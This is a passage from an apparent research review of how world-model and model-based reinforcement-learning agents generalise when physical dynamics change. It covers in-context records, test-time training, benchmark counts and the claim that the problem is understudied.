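Records from another map worked just as well for prediction, so the models were using the effects of actions rather than recognising the scene. Records from a wrong rule were worse than no records, which is a risk for a robot that keeps its old records after its load changes. Moving the actions to the wrong records still gave slightly better predictions than having no records, probably because the images showed which way the agent tended to drift, but this didn't help the agent reach goals. Reversing the order of the records made no difference because the attention layer ignores order.

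The models did more than look up the most similar record. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues withheld one rule at a time and compared the world model with a baseline that found the closest record and copied its outcome or its change. The world model did better on all 13 withheld rules. With a south wind, for example, it predicted 90.3% of moves correctly, while the baseline predicted 47.3%. The models could still miss what was new about a rule, as with the row gate, where they kept predicting movement through a barrier.

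The gains were smaller when continuous forces lay outside the training range. PointMass was tested with motor strengths of −4 and 4, and accuracy measured how often the model's prediction picked out the correct next image from 64 candidates. It averaged 11.7% without records and only 32.9% with 256. Even so, the share of goals reached rose from 10.4% to 53.1% at a strength of 4, and from 21.9% to 47.9% at −4. On a simulated arm with the same unseen strengths, prediction accuracy rose only from about 3% to 12%.

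### More pretraining

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the same records become more useful to a model that has had more pretraining. They used 14 levels of compute in MechanismGrid, the highest about 5,000 times the lowest, and 12 levels in KeyDoor, a grid world where the agent must collect a key to open a door. At each level they tried several combinations of model size and amount of data, and kept the one with the lowest training loss. All the models were small, with at most 790,000 parameters.

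The lowest training loss followed an approximate power law in compute. Ten times as much compute reduced it by about 15% in MechanismGrid and 30% in KeyDoor.

The smallest MechanismGrid model predicted 30.5% of moves correctly on unseen pairs, with or without records. The largest predicted 34.6% correctly without records and 69.1% with 256 records, so the benefit of records grew by 34.5 percentage points between the smallest and largest models. In KeyDoor it grew by 75.7 points. Models therefore have to learn to use records, and the smallest ones had not. KeyDoor's unseen combinations were also closer to the training data, because its models had trained on some combined rules as well as single ones.

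In MechanismGrid, however, accuracy levelled off near 70%, and at high compute the squared error on unseen pairs began to rise. Errors from different models are hard to compare because their embeddings can have different scales, so Yan and colleagues also followed six models through training. Late in training, the error on familiar rules fell in all six, but the error on unseen pairs rose in five, by between 3% and 22%. They call this compositional overfitting. Accuracy could stay level because it depends only on which candidate state is closest to the prediction, so a prediction can get worse and still count as correct.

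The benefit of 256 records fell more in navigation, from a peak of 45.9 percentage points to 26.6 at the highest compute. Each compute level had only one main training run, but the decline after the peak was general and not due to one bad result.

### Bad predictions and bad scoring

An agent can miss its goal because of bad predictions, or because the planner misjudges how close the predicted outcomes are to the goal. Yan and colleagues separated these failures by comparing two planners that use the same world model and search settings. The planner mentioned earlier uses what they call an oracle, an exact way to decode predicted states and measure their distance from the goal. The ordinary planner estimates that distance with a small learned network.

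In KeyDoor, with 256 records, the oracle reached nearly every goal at the higher compute levels, while the ordinary planner did much worse. The predictions were therefore good enough, and most of the ordinary planner's failures came from reading or scoring them. In MechanismGrid, the oracle also did better than the ordinary planner, but its success still declined at high compute. Poor scoring cannot explain that decline, which coincided with rising prediction error on unseen pairs.

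The oracle replaces both the reading of the embedding and the distance estimate, so it doesn't show which was at fault. One likely weakness is that the distance network never receives the records. When the wind blows toward the south, a goal five cells to the north takes more moves to reach than one five cells to the south, but the network gets no direct information about the wind's direction. The world model can therefore adapt to a new rule while the planner's distance estimates stay fitted to the old ones.

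### Recognising an environment or learning it

*Context and Diversity Matter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways that records can help a model, which it calls environment recognition and environment learning. In recognition, the weights already contain a predictor for each training environment, and the records only identify which one to use. In learning, the model works out the new dynamics from the records. If a model trained on 1 kg and 2 kg carts is given a 1.2 kg cart, recognition would at best select the predictor for the 1 kg cart, while learning could predict the new cart's response correctly.

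They derive a bound on the error of each method, where the error is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place:

recognition error ≤ min[α(N − 1)/(3√T), D] + B

learning error ≤ √(2|O||S||A| ln(4|O|/δ)) / √T

N is the number of training environments, T the number of steps in the context, and α a constant. D is the largest difference between any two training environments, and B is the difference between the new environment and the best-matching predictor in the weights. |O|, |S| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations, states and actions, and the learning bound holds with probability 1 − δ.

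A longer context reduces the learning bound towards zero, but B always remains in the recognition bound. During training, B is close to zero because every environment is familiar, so a model can do well by recognition alone. More training environments raise the recognition bound and leave the learning bound unchanged, so variety should push a model towards learning. More complicated environments have the opposite effect.

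The theorem gives little indication of the size of real errors. It assumes the records cover all states and actions evenly, and it treats learning as counting outcomes separately for each state and action. For an empty 17-by-17 grid with five commands, the learning bound at 95% confidence applies only after about 97 million steps. Yan and colleagues' models needed 256 records on a grid of that size, because a rule learned in one cell also holds in others.

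Wang, Chen and colleagues tested the prediction about variety on cart-and-pole systems with different gravity, masses and pole lengths. They kept the amount of data roughly constant and varied the number of environments it came from.

- A model trained on one environment did not learn to use the context.
- With four environments, the model used the context well in those four but did much worse in others, as recognition would imply.
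- Sixteen environments from a wide range gave about the same results as 8,000 from a narrow range.
- With 8,000 environments from the wide range, the model did clearly better than all the others on unseen systems.

Both the range of the physics and the number of environments therefore mattered. A version of the four-environment model saved partway through training generalised better than the finished one. Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute this to a shift from using the context to relying on memorised environments. A similar shift may explain why the error on unseen pairs rose late in training in MechanismGrid, although no one has tested that.

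They also trained models on first-person views of mazes, using 10,000-step recordings from either 128 or 32,000 mazes. They scored the predicted images in decibels, where 10 more decibels means a tenth of the squared error. After 10,000 steps of context, the model trained on 128 mazes scored 26.0 in familiar mazes and 21.5 in new ones. The one trained on 32,000 did almost as well in new mazes (24.7) as in familiar ones (25.1). When they shuffled some of the observations in the context, the predictions of the model trained on more mazes worsened more, which suggests that it relied more on its context. The new mazes differ mostly in layout and texture, so the cart-and-pole results are better evidence about physics. None of these experiments tested control.

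### Where the records come from

Yan and colleagues' agents collect their records by acting at random before the task, so their adaptation is few-shot. Luo and colleagues' PhysiCalWorld also needs an exploratory clip from the test environment. It compresses the clip into a single token that the world model can reuse in every prediction. In training, the clip and the transition to predict come from the same physical configuration, so the training data must identify which recordings share a configuration but need not include their masses or friction values.

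The token raised the success rate on the ball-bouncing task from 44.0% to 80.0%, which is 84% of the gain from using the true physical values. On the puck-sliding task it raised the rate from 26.7% to 56.0%, or 73% of that gain, but on the two-jointed arm it gave only 27%. A version that read every frame of the clip for each prediction was slower and reached similar success rates on these three tasks, so compressing the clip into a token lost little. Performance also dropped much less with the token than with the true value when the arm's damping was outside the training range. The clip must show the relevant physics, such as the puck sliding.

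*In-Context World Modeling for Robotic Control* (2026) applies the same idea to robot policies that follow written instructions. Before the task, the robot makes some movements of its own, and the policy takes the results as input. This clearly improved performance, in simulation and on real robots, when the camera was in a new position, which changes the observations but not the physics.

*LeMémoire* has no separate exploration phase. Its agent stores every transition from its tasks and keeps them across episodes. Each entry also includes the prediction error of an older model that covers only the standard physics, so the memory records how the new environment differs. A small network condenses the entries into a code of 16 numbers and updates it before every plan, while the weights stay fixed.

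The table gives success rates on the block-pushing task. The second column is for runs where the memory stays empty, and the third is for runs where it fills up during each episode and is then erased.

| Test physics | Trained without memory | Memory always empty | Memory erased after each episode | Memory kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the training range | 56.3% | 63.6% | 67.9% | 86.3% |
| Outside the range | 50.3% | 56.4% | 59.8% | 72.3% |
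| New kinds of change | 66.5% | 75.5% | 75.2% | 84.5% |
| Several changes at once | 32.0% | 40.0% | 42.0% | 53.2% |

One earlier episode supplied most of the information. In four of the altered environments, the typical error in predicting where a push would leave the block fell from 31 pixels with an empty memory to 12 after one episode and 10 after 150. As in MechanismGrid, wrong records hurt performance. When the environment had several changes at once, a memory from a different environment cut success to 19.8%.

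In the same tests, PhysiCalWorld scored 82.2%, 66.4%, 80.0% and 37.2% on the four rows. The memory model's lead is partly due to the use of true physical values to guide its code during training. Without that guidance, it scored 82.6%, 65.7%, 80.3% and 47.3%, so it was clearly ahead of PhysiCalWorld only when several changes occurred at once.

Results on real robot data are much weaker. A memory from the same scene reduced the error in predicting a wrist camera's view by 1.3% on average. This test used recordings, so no robot planned with the predictions.

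### Changing the weights instead

The alternative is test-time training, which continues to train the world model after deployment. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) takes one gradient step each time the agent replans, using the five most recent transitions. It updates only a few layers and restores the original weights after each episode. GrBAL is similar, but its pretraining, unlike AdaJEPA's, prepares the weights for such steps.

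AdaJEPA's gains under changed physics were small. In a maze where the agent steers a point mass, the frozen model reached 84.0% of goals with normal physics, 82.0% with a fifth of the mass and 76.0% with 20 times the damping. AdaJEPA raised the last two figures to 86.7% and 78.7%, each measured over 150 episodes. The frozen model had lost little performance under the changed physics, and Wang, Bounou and colleagues suggest that it was already inferring the physics from its last three frames. In unseen mazes, the frozen model reached 49.3% of goals and the best version of AdaJEPA reached 70.7%.

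*JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model's updates from one episode to the next. It stores all of the agent's new experience and retrains only the part of the model that predicts the next latent state. The method was tested on eight changes to the dynamics, including rotated or delayed commands and altered contact forces. Over 500 episodes, prediction error fell by 83% on average and the best task score rose from 0.267 to 0.678, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 0.678 is the highest average at any of ten checkpoints, so it is a little optimistic. In a control experiment, the best score was 0.729 when the updates carried over and 0.289 when the model was reset before each episode.

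The model in these experiments had trained under a single set of dynamics. In-context models need many training environments before they can use records, so test-time training is more practical when those are unavailable. It may also cope better with changes that an in-context model never learned to interpret. In a cube-moving task with new kinds of change, *LeMémoire* reports 66.2% success for AdaJEPA and 61.4% for its own model. On block-pushing, however, AdaJEPA did slightly worse than the same model without updates, and carrying its updates over between episodes lowered its success further. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether their model still worked under the original physics after adapting.

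### Performance before any records arrive

Most of these gains depend on experience gathered before the scored episode, so the relevant scores for zero-shot performance are those without records. In MechanismGrid, even the largest increase in compute barely raised accuracy without records on unseen pairs. Much of the remaining error is unavoidable, because a single image doesn't show which way a command will move the agent.

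Low accuracy need not mean failure at the task, as Yan and colleagues' tests on single withheld rules show. These are the scores without records:

| Unseen rule | Correct predictions | Goals reached, ordinary planner | Goals reached, oracle planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 67.5% | 18.8% | 97.4% |
| South wind | 27.0% | 32.3% | 80.2% |
| Left and right swapped | 47.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Commands rotated by 180 degrees | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |

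The model predicted more moves correctly with left and right swapped than in the wind, but the oracle planner reached 80.2% of goals in the wind and none with the swap. Wind puts the agent in a slightly wrong cell, which it can correct for when it replans. When the commands are swapped, every correction fails, as with the cart's swapped wires.

These agents could not learn during the task because Yan and colleagues kept the set of records fixed. An agent that adds records as it acts would still be zero-shot in Kirk and colleagues' sense. One example is the block-pushing model with its memory erased after each episode. Outside the training range, it succeeded 59.8% of the time, compared with 56.4% when the memory stayed empty and 72.3% when it carried over between episodes. Adapting within an episode thus provided only about a fifth of the memory's benefit. The records were informative, but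 each episode adds at most ten, and the agent has to make its first pushes without any.

Training on varied environments helps a model learn from context, but it can also make the model's first prediction worse. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested four models in unseen mazes. The one trained on long recordings from 32,000 mazes scored lowest after one step of context, at 16.4 decibels, but highest after ten steps, at 21.2.

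## Whether the problem is understudied, and why

Prasanna and colleagues give two reasons why small changes in the dynamics still cause problems for model-based agents: the agents are complicated, and zero-shot generalisation "remains an understudied domain" for model-based reinforcement learning. If the second reason is right, more research along existing lines might remove much of the brittleness, but if researchers have already worked on the problem for years, it is probably too hard for that to work.

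### Where the claim comes from

Kirk and colleagues wrote in their survey, which Prasanna and colleagues cite, that very little work had applied model-based reinforcement learning to zero-shot benchmarks, and described the MuZero experiments on Procgen as an initial example. Anand and colleagues, who ran those experiments, had similarly argued in November 2021 that the generalisation ability of model-based agents was poorly understood because researchers had benchmarked model-free agents instead.

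Kirk and colleagues reviewed the literature themselves, so their statement is evidence. Prasanna and colleagues' 2024 version adds no evidence and makes the statement look more recent than it is. The journal version of Kirk and colleagues' survey came out in January 2023, but the newest environments and methods in its tables date from 2021, so the statement describes the field as it stood around then.

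In October 2026, Mesbah and Wu called the zero-shot generalisation of world models "relatively underexplored" in continual model-based reinforcement learning. This claim is narrower than one about model-based reinforcement learning as a whole, and they give no count of papers to support it. Their experiments moved agents to new rooms without changing the rules of movement.

Other researchers had raised the question independently. To test the common belief that learning a model makes agents more robust, *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) added outputs that predicted the next state and reward to two model-free agents. With few training seeds, the modified agents showed a generalisation gap on a reaching task where the original agents had none, and a larger gap than the originals on a throwing task. *Investigating the role of model-based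 learning in exploration and transfer* (2023) noted that earlier work had shown models helping in some cases but had given little insight into when or why. Neither study isolates zero-shot performance under changed physics, because the first varied random seeds and the second allowed fine-tuning.

### What the survey's counts show

Kirk and colleagues make two separate observations. Model-based methods are under-explored for zero-shot generalisation of any kind, and researchers have studied changes in dynamics only in limited settings. People who call this report's subject understudied combine the two:

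1. Most methods for zero-shot generalisation are model-free.
2. Most benchmarks for it vary something other than the dynamics.
3. Therefore few studies test model-based agents under changed dynamics.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose 10 of 100 papers are model-based and 20 change the dynamics. The number that do both could be anything from 0 to 10.

Kirk and colleagues' survey has tables that list each method under the kinds of variation its developers tested. More than a quarter of the entries under dynamics are methods that learn a predictive model. These entries come from seven papers and include GrBAL, multiple choice learning, Augmented World Models, and a method that trains a policy inside a world model and randomises that model by switching off parts of its network. Only a few other model-based methods appear anywhere in the tables, so model-based researchers had studied changed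 dynamics more than any other kind of variation.

The tables also leave out CaDM, from 2020. Prasanna and colleagues include it in a list of seven model-based papers on hidden context, and only the Augmented World Models paper appears in both the tables and that list. Together, the tables and the list contain thirteen papers, published between 2018 and 2023. At least one is a few-shot study, because Prasanna and colleagues say that its agent needs many interactions with the test environment. Thirteen papers in five years is not many, but it is more than "very little work" suggests.

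For benchmarks, Kirk and colleagues counted which properties each of 55 environments can vary:

| What varies | Environments that vary it | Environments that vary nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| States, such as layouts | 42 | 9 |
| Observations, such as colours | 29 | 10 |
| Rewards | 20 | 0 |
| Dynamics | 19 | 1 |

These figures show that, up to 2021, benchmark designers varied dynamics less than half as often as states. They do not show how many studies changed the dynamics, because each environment counts once, however many papers use it.

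The lone environment in the last row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it is a suite for testing the difficulties of real-world control and its designers did not intend it for zero-shot tests. CARL counts as varying all four properties, but Prasanna and colleagues used it to change only gravity. Of the 19 environments that vary dynamics, 17 have at least some settings that a researcher can control directly. In the other two, a random seed determines everything, so researchers cannot easily change one property while holding the rest fixed.

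For physics in particular, though, the figure of 19 is too high. Only five of the environments are listed as continuous control, one is a driving simulator, and CARL is a mixed collection. Most of the others are games, grid worlds or text adventures, where "dynamics" can mean rules such as which potion turns into which.

### Reasons for the neglect

Kirk and colleagues explain the benchmark figures by noting that it is generally easier to recolour a scene or rearrange its objects than to build a simulator with adjustable physics. This is plausible for a new game, but it does not explain a shortage of studies on simulated robots, whose masses and joints researchers could already change. For example, Nagabandi and colleagues disabled legs in 2018, and Lee and colleagues scaled masses and damping in 2020. *ODRL* (2024), a benchmark for changed dynamics, supplies its altered tasks as XML files.

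Standard benchmarks also gave researchers little reason to study the problem. Kirk et al. and Anand et al. both point out that the most popular ones train and test an agent in the same environment, so an agent that fails under any change can still get a top score. Anand et al. say that model-free research had the same problem, but that model-free researchers then took up generalisation benchmarks such as Procgen and Meta-World, while model-based researchers mostly did not.

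Part of the reason the problem is understudied may be that model-based researchers focused on data efficiency. According to Anand and colleagues, most model-based work pursued this goal, even when its stated motivation was better generalisation. Researchers can show that an agent learns from less data without ever testing it outside its training environment. Anand and colleagues do not say that this focus caused the neglect, so the causal link is an inference.

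Meta-reinforcement learning might have addressed this problem, because it aims to prepare agents for unfamiliar tasks. But Kirk and colleagues say that most of it focuses on few-shot adaptation, and Anand and colleagues say that it has been mainly model-free. The first explanation is partly a matter of definition, because Kirk and colleagues exclude methods that need several episodes in the test environment. Their survey would therefore include little zero-shot work from meta-learning even if researchers in that field had studied changed dynamics intensively.

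Borrowed methods pushed research in the same direction. Kirk and colleagues observe that many techniques came from supervised learning, particularly computer vision, where the usual difficulty is new lighting and backgrounds. Their tables support this, since under data augmentation, which trains an agent on altered copies of its data, they list ten entries tested on changed observations, two on changed states and none on changed dynamics.

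This is because someone who recolours an image of the cart can keep the recorded action and outcome, since neither depends on colour. To turn a record of a 1 kg cart into one of a 2 kg cart, they would have to change the outcome, which requires knowing how mass affects motion. Augmented World Models later avoided this difficulty by scaling the predicted changes of state, without claiming that each scaling matched a real physical change. Work on appearance has also continued with *VIGOR* (October 2026), a model-based zero-shot method for new camera angles and colours.

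The last explanation is that robotics already had an answer that did not need a learned world model. This is an inference too, although Kirk and colleagues say that much of the work on changed dynamics concerns the transfer of policies from simulation to real robots. A well-known example is rapid motor adaptation, or RMA, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2021 for legged robots. In simulation, they randomise physical properties c and train an encoder μ to compress them into a short code z, which the policy π receives along with the state s:

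z = μ(c), a = π(s, z)

A real robot cannot read c from a simulator, so a second network φ learns to recover the code z from recent states and actions by minimising the squared error ‖φ(history) − z‖². On the robot, φ supplies the code and the policy's weights stay fixed. This is zero-shot generalisation with adaptation within each episode, but RMA never predicts the next state.

A learned world model offers less to a team that already has a fast simulator, because the simulator provides the dynamics and can easily generate the data that a world model would save. But where no good simulator exists, as with cloth or a pile of gravel, the transfer of model-free policies from simulation cannot explain why researchers left world models untested.

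Nobody has tested any of these explanations, for example by asking researchers why they chose their benchmarks. Anand and colleagues also suggest a different reading of the evidence, in which plenty of model-based work does measure generalisation, but each method usually has its own custom task, so the overall state of the field is hard to judge. For example, the half-cheetah scores for multiple choice learning differed by a factor of two between papers with different test settings.

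### Older work under other names

Engineers dealt with changed dynamics long before deep reinforcement learning. Adaptive control developed in the 1950s, largely because of aircraft, whose response to the controls changes with speed and altitude. A common kind of adaptive controller continually estimates the unknown quantities in an equation and acts as if the current estimates were correct.

For the cart, the unknown quantity is 1/m. Let θ be the controller's estimate of it. After a push u changes the speed by Δv, the controller could move θ halfway towards the value that this push implies:

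θ′ = θ + ½[Δv/(u dt) − θ]

Suppose it starts with θ = 1, the correct value for a 1 kg cart, but the cart weighs 1.2 kg. With exact measurements, the estimated mass is 1.09 kg after one push and 1.19 kg after five. GrBAL's gradient step applies the same idea to a neural network's weights instead of a single number.

The related field of system identification estimates such quantities from data, before or during operation. Kirk and colleagues describe a 2017 method that brought system identification into deep reinforcement learning by estimating the context online and passing it to a policy. RMA differs mainly in learning its own encoding of the context. Prasanna and colleagues mention an earlier study, from 2009, in which an agent controlling a helicopter used known context parameters to estimate the wind.

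These methods weaken the claim that the problem is understudied, because a controller that learns the inverse of an object's mass and uses it to choose how hard to push is model-based by the usual definition. But its designer supplied the equation and left only one number unknown. A learned world model has to infer the relationship between force, mass and speed from data, possibly from images. Guarantees for adaptive controllers therefore do not apply to agents such as Dreamer.

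Robust reinforcement learning, which Kirk and colleagues trace back to a paper from 2000, does not try to identify the context. It looks for the policy whose worst result is best:

max over π of [min over c in U of J_c(π)]

U is the set of contexts that the designer wants to guard against, and J_c(π) is the policy's expected return in context c. Some versions define U as all transition functions within a certain distance of the original. Others train an adversary to disturb the agent as harmfully as it can.

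The cart that has to stop at a wall shows how this differs from domain randomisation. Suppose 99 carts in 100 weigh 1 kg and the other weighs 1.2 kg. Braking at 0.5 m incurs no penalty with a light cart, but a heavy one crashes, for a penalty of 10. Braking at 0.6 m is safe for both, but a light cart stops short, for a penalty of 0.2. The average penalty is 0.10 for late braking and about 0.20 for early braking. A policy that optimises the average therefore brakes late and crashes once in a hundred runs, whereas the robust policy always brakes early.

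Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, writes that domain randomisation tends to produce policies that are not the best for any particular environment, while worst-case training lowers average performance further because it makes policies very cautious. Agents that know or infer the context can avoid both problems. Biedenkapp also says that recent research on contextual reinforcement learning has focused mostly on physical quantities, and would like to see more work on contexts such as team roles, energy budgets and traffic laws.

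That contrasts sharply with the 2024 claim, which Biedenkapp co-authored, that zero-shot generalisation was understudied. The two statements are compatible because the 2024 claim concerned only model-based agents. Together they imply that researchers had not neglected the physics.

### Newer counts and benchmarks

No later survey appears to have repeated Kirk and colleagues' count, but several provide partial updates. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 160 benchmarks for robots, embodied agents and world models published between 2017 and 2026. Of these, 113 run an agent in its environment and score its success, 43 score only predictions or generated video, and four turn predictions into actions and score the outcome.

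Only 11 of the 160 explicitly compare a world model with a policy that maps observations and instructions directly to actions. Jena and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot yet tell whether world models give robots an advantage. They do not count how many benchmarks change the dynamics, so we can't tell from their figures whether the proportion has improved on Kirk and colleagues' 19 out of 55. One benchmark in their catalogue, Physion++, requires a model to infer physical properties while observing a scene, but the model is scored on its predictions and takes no actions.

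Two other surveys suggest that changed dynamics is still not a standard benchmark category. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) divides benchmarks into those that test predictions, usefulness for a task, or physical consistency. A test with a heavier load could belong to any of these groups, but none requires such a test. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) finds that current benchmarks still specify contact, force and deformation too loosely, which would make it hard to test a precise change in friction.

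New benchmarks have filled some of the gap. *ODRL* covers changes in dynamics, but it provides data from the changed environment and tests how well a policy adapts using that data. *Building2Building* (2026) has 6,000 simulated buildings, divided into training and test sets, in which an agent controls heating and cooling. One of its four settings keeps the reward and available actions fixed and varies only how the buildings respond. Kirk and colleagues found only one environment that isolated dynamics in this way. *Building2Building* does so on a much larger scale, but its buildings are very different from walking robots.

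Research on this problem has grown most clearly in joint-embedding world models, the family that includes DINO-WM. *LeMémoire* compares the test suites used for planning with these models. DINO-WM and LeWM were originally tested with one set of dynamics per environment. The table lists later work, including Semigroup-JEPA, whose model receives the changed physical parameter as an input.

| Method | Date | Test conditions with changed dynamics | Kinds of change |
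|---|---|---|---|
| AdaJEPA | June 2026 | 2 | 2 |
| Semigroup-JEPA | September 2026 | 25 per task | 1 |
| JEPA-TTT | October 2026 | 8 | 5 |
| PhysiCalWorld | October 2026 | 60 | 6 |
| LeMémoire | November 2026 | 82 | 16 |

The comparison comes from the team with the largest suite, and the number of conditions only roughly measures thoroughness. PhysiCalWorld ran five episodes per condition, while AdaJEPA and LeMémoire ran 150. Even so, a family of models that had almost no such tests before the summer of 2026 had several suites by the end of November.

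Research on methods grew just as quickly. *LeMémoire* cites six approaches that update a world model, or its estimate of the environment, by optimisation at test time. The oldest is by Nagabandi and colleagues, and the other five appeared between June and October 2026. There are also in-context models, such as Yan and colleagues', which adapt without optimisation.

However, much of this work moves away from the zero-shot question, because PhysiCalWorld, JEPA-TTT, LeMémoire and Yan and colleagues' agents all use experience from before the scored episode. AdaJEPA does not, but Wang and colleagues conclude from it that world models should keep training during deployment. More papers on adaptation may therefore not mean more measurements of first-episode performance.

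### The version that survives

Control engineers have studied changed dynamics for some seventy years, and the subject is central to moving robot policies out of simulation, so the broad claim that researchers have neglected it is wrong. The narrower claim that model-based researchers have neglected it was already doubtful in 2021, when changed dynamics was the best-covered kind of variation among the model-based methods in Kirk and colleagues' survey, and the papers of 2025 and 2026 have made that claim out of date.

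There is much better support for the claim that few studies take a leading world-model agent, change only the dynamics and report its first-episode performance alongside that of a comparable model-free agent. Prasanna and colleagues called theirs the first principled study of how Dreamer generalises, but their study included no model-free agent. Anand and colleagues kept the physics fixed. Hamed and colleagues came closest to this comparison, although their algorithms did not all collect data in the same way.

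Shared tests are also scarce. Prasanna and colleagues and Röder and colleagues both used CARL, but each joint-embedding method in the table came with its own test suite. Randomising the physics is not enough to make a good test either, since Smirnov and colleagues showed that a context encoder may still have almost nothing to add.

Changes over time have received even less attention. Biedenkapp points out that contextual reinforcement learning usually treats the context as fixed, whereas a real robot may step from a path onto grass mid-task. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) trains model-free agents on contexts that change over time. One of its comparison agents, a two-legged walker, trained in three fixed contexts and received their values as input. It scored 114 in familiar conditions, but −10 when the context was below the training range and −48 when it was above. Comparable tests of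 world models are rare. One is in *LeMémoire*, where the world switches every 25 episodes and the agent takes about ten episodes to readjust.
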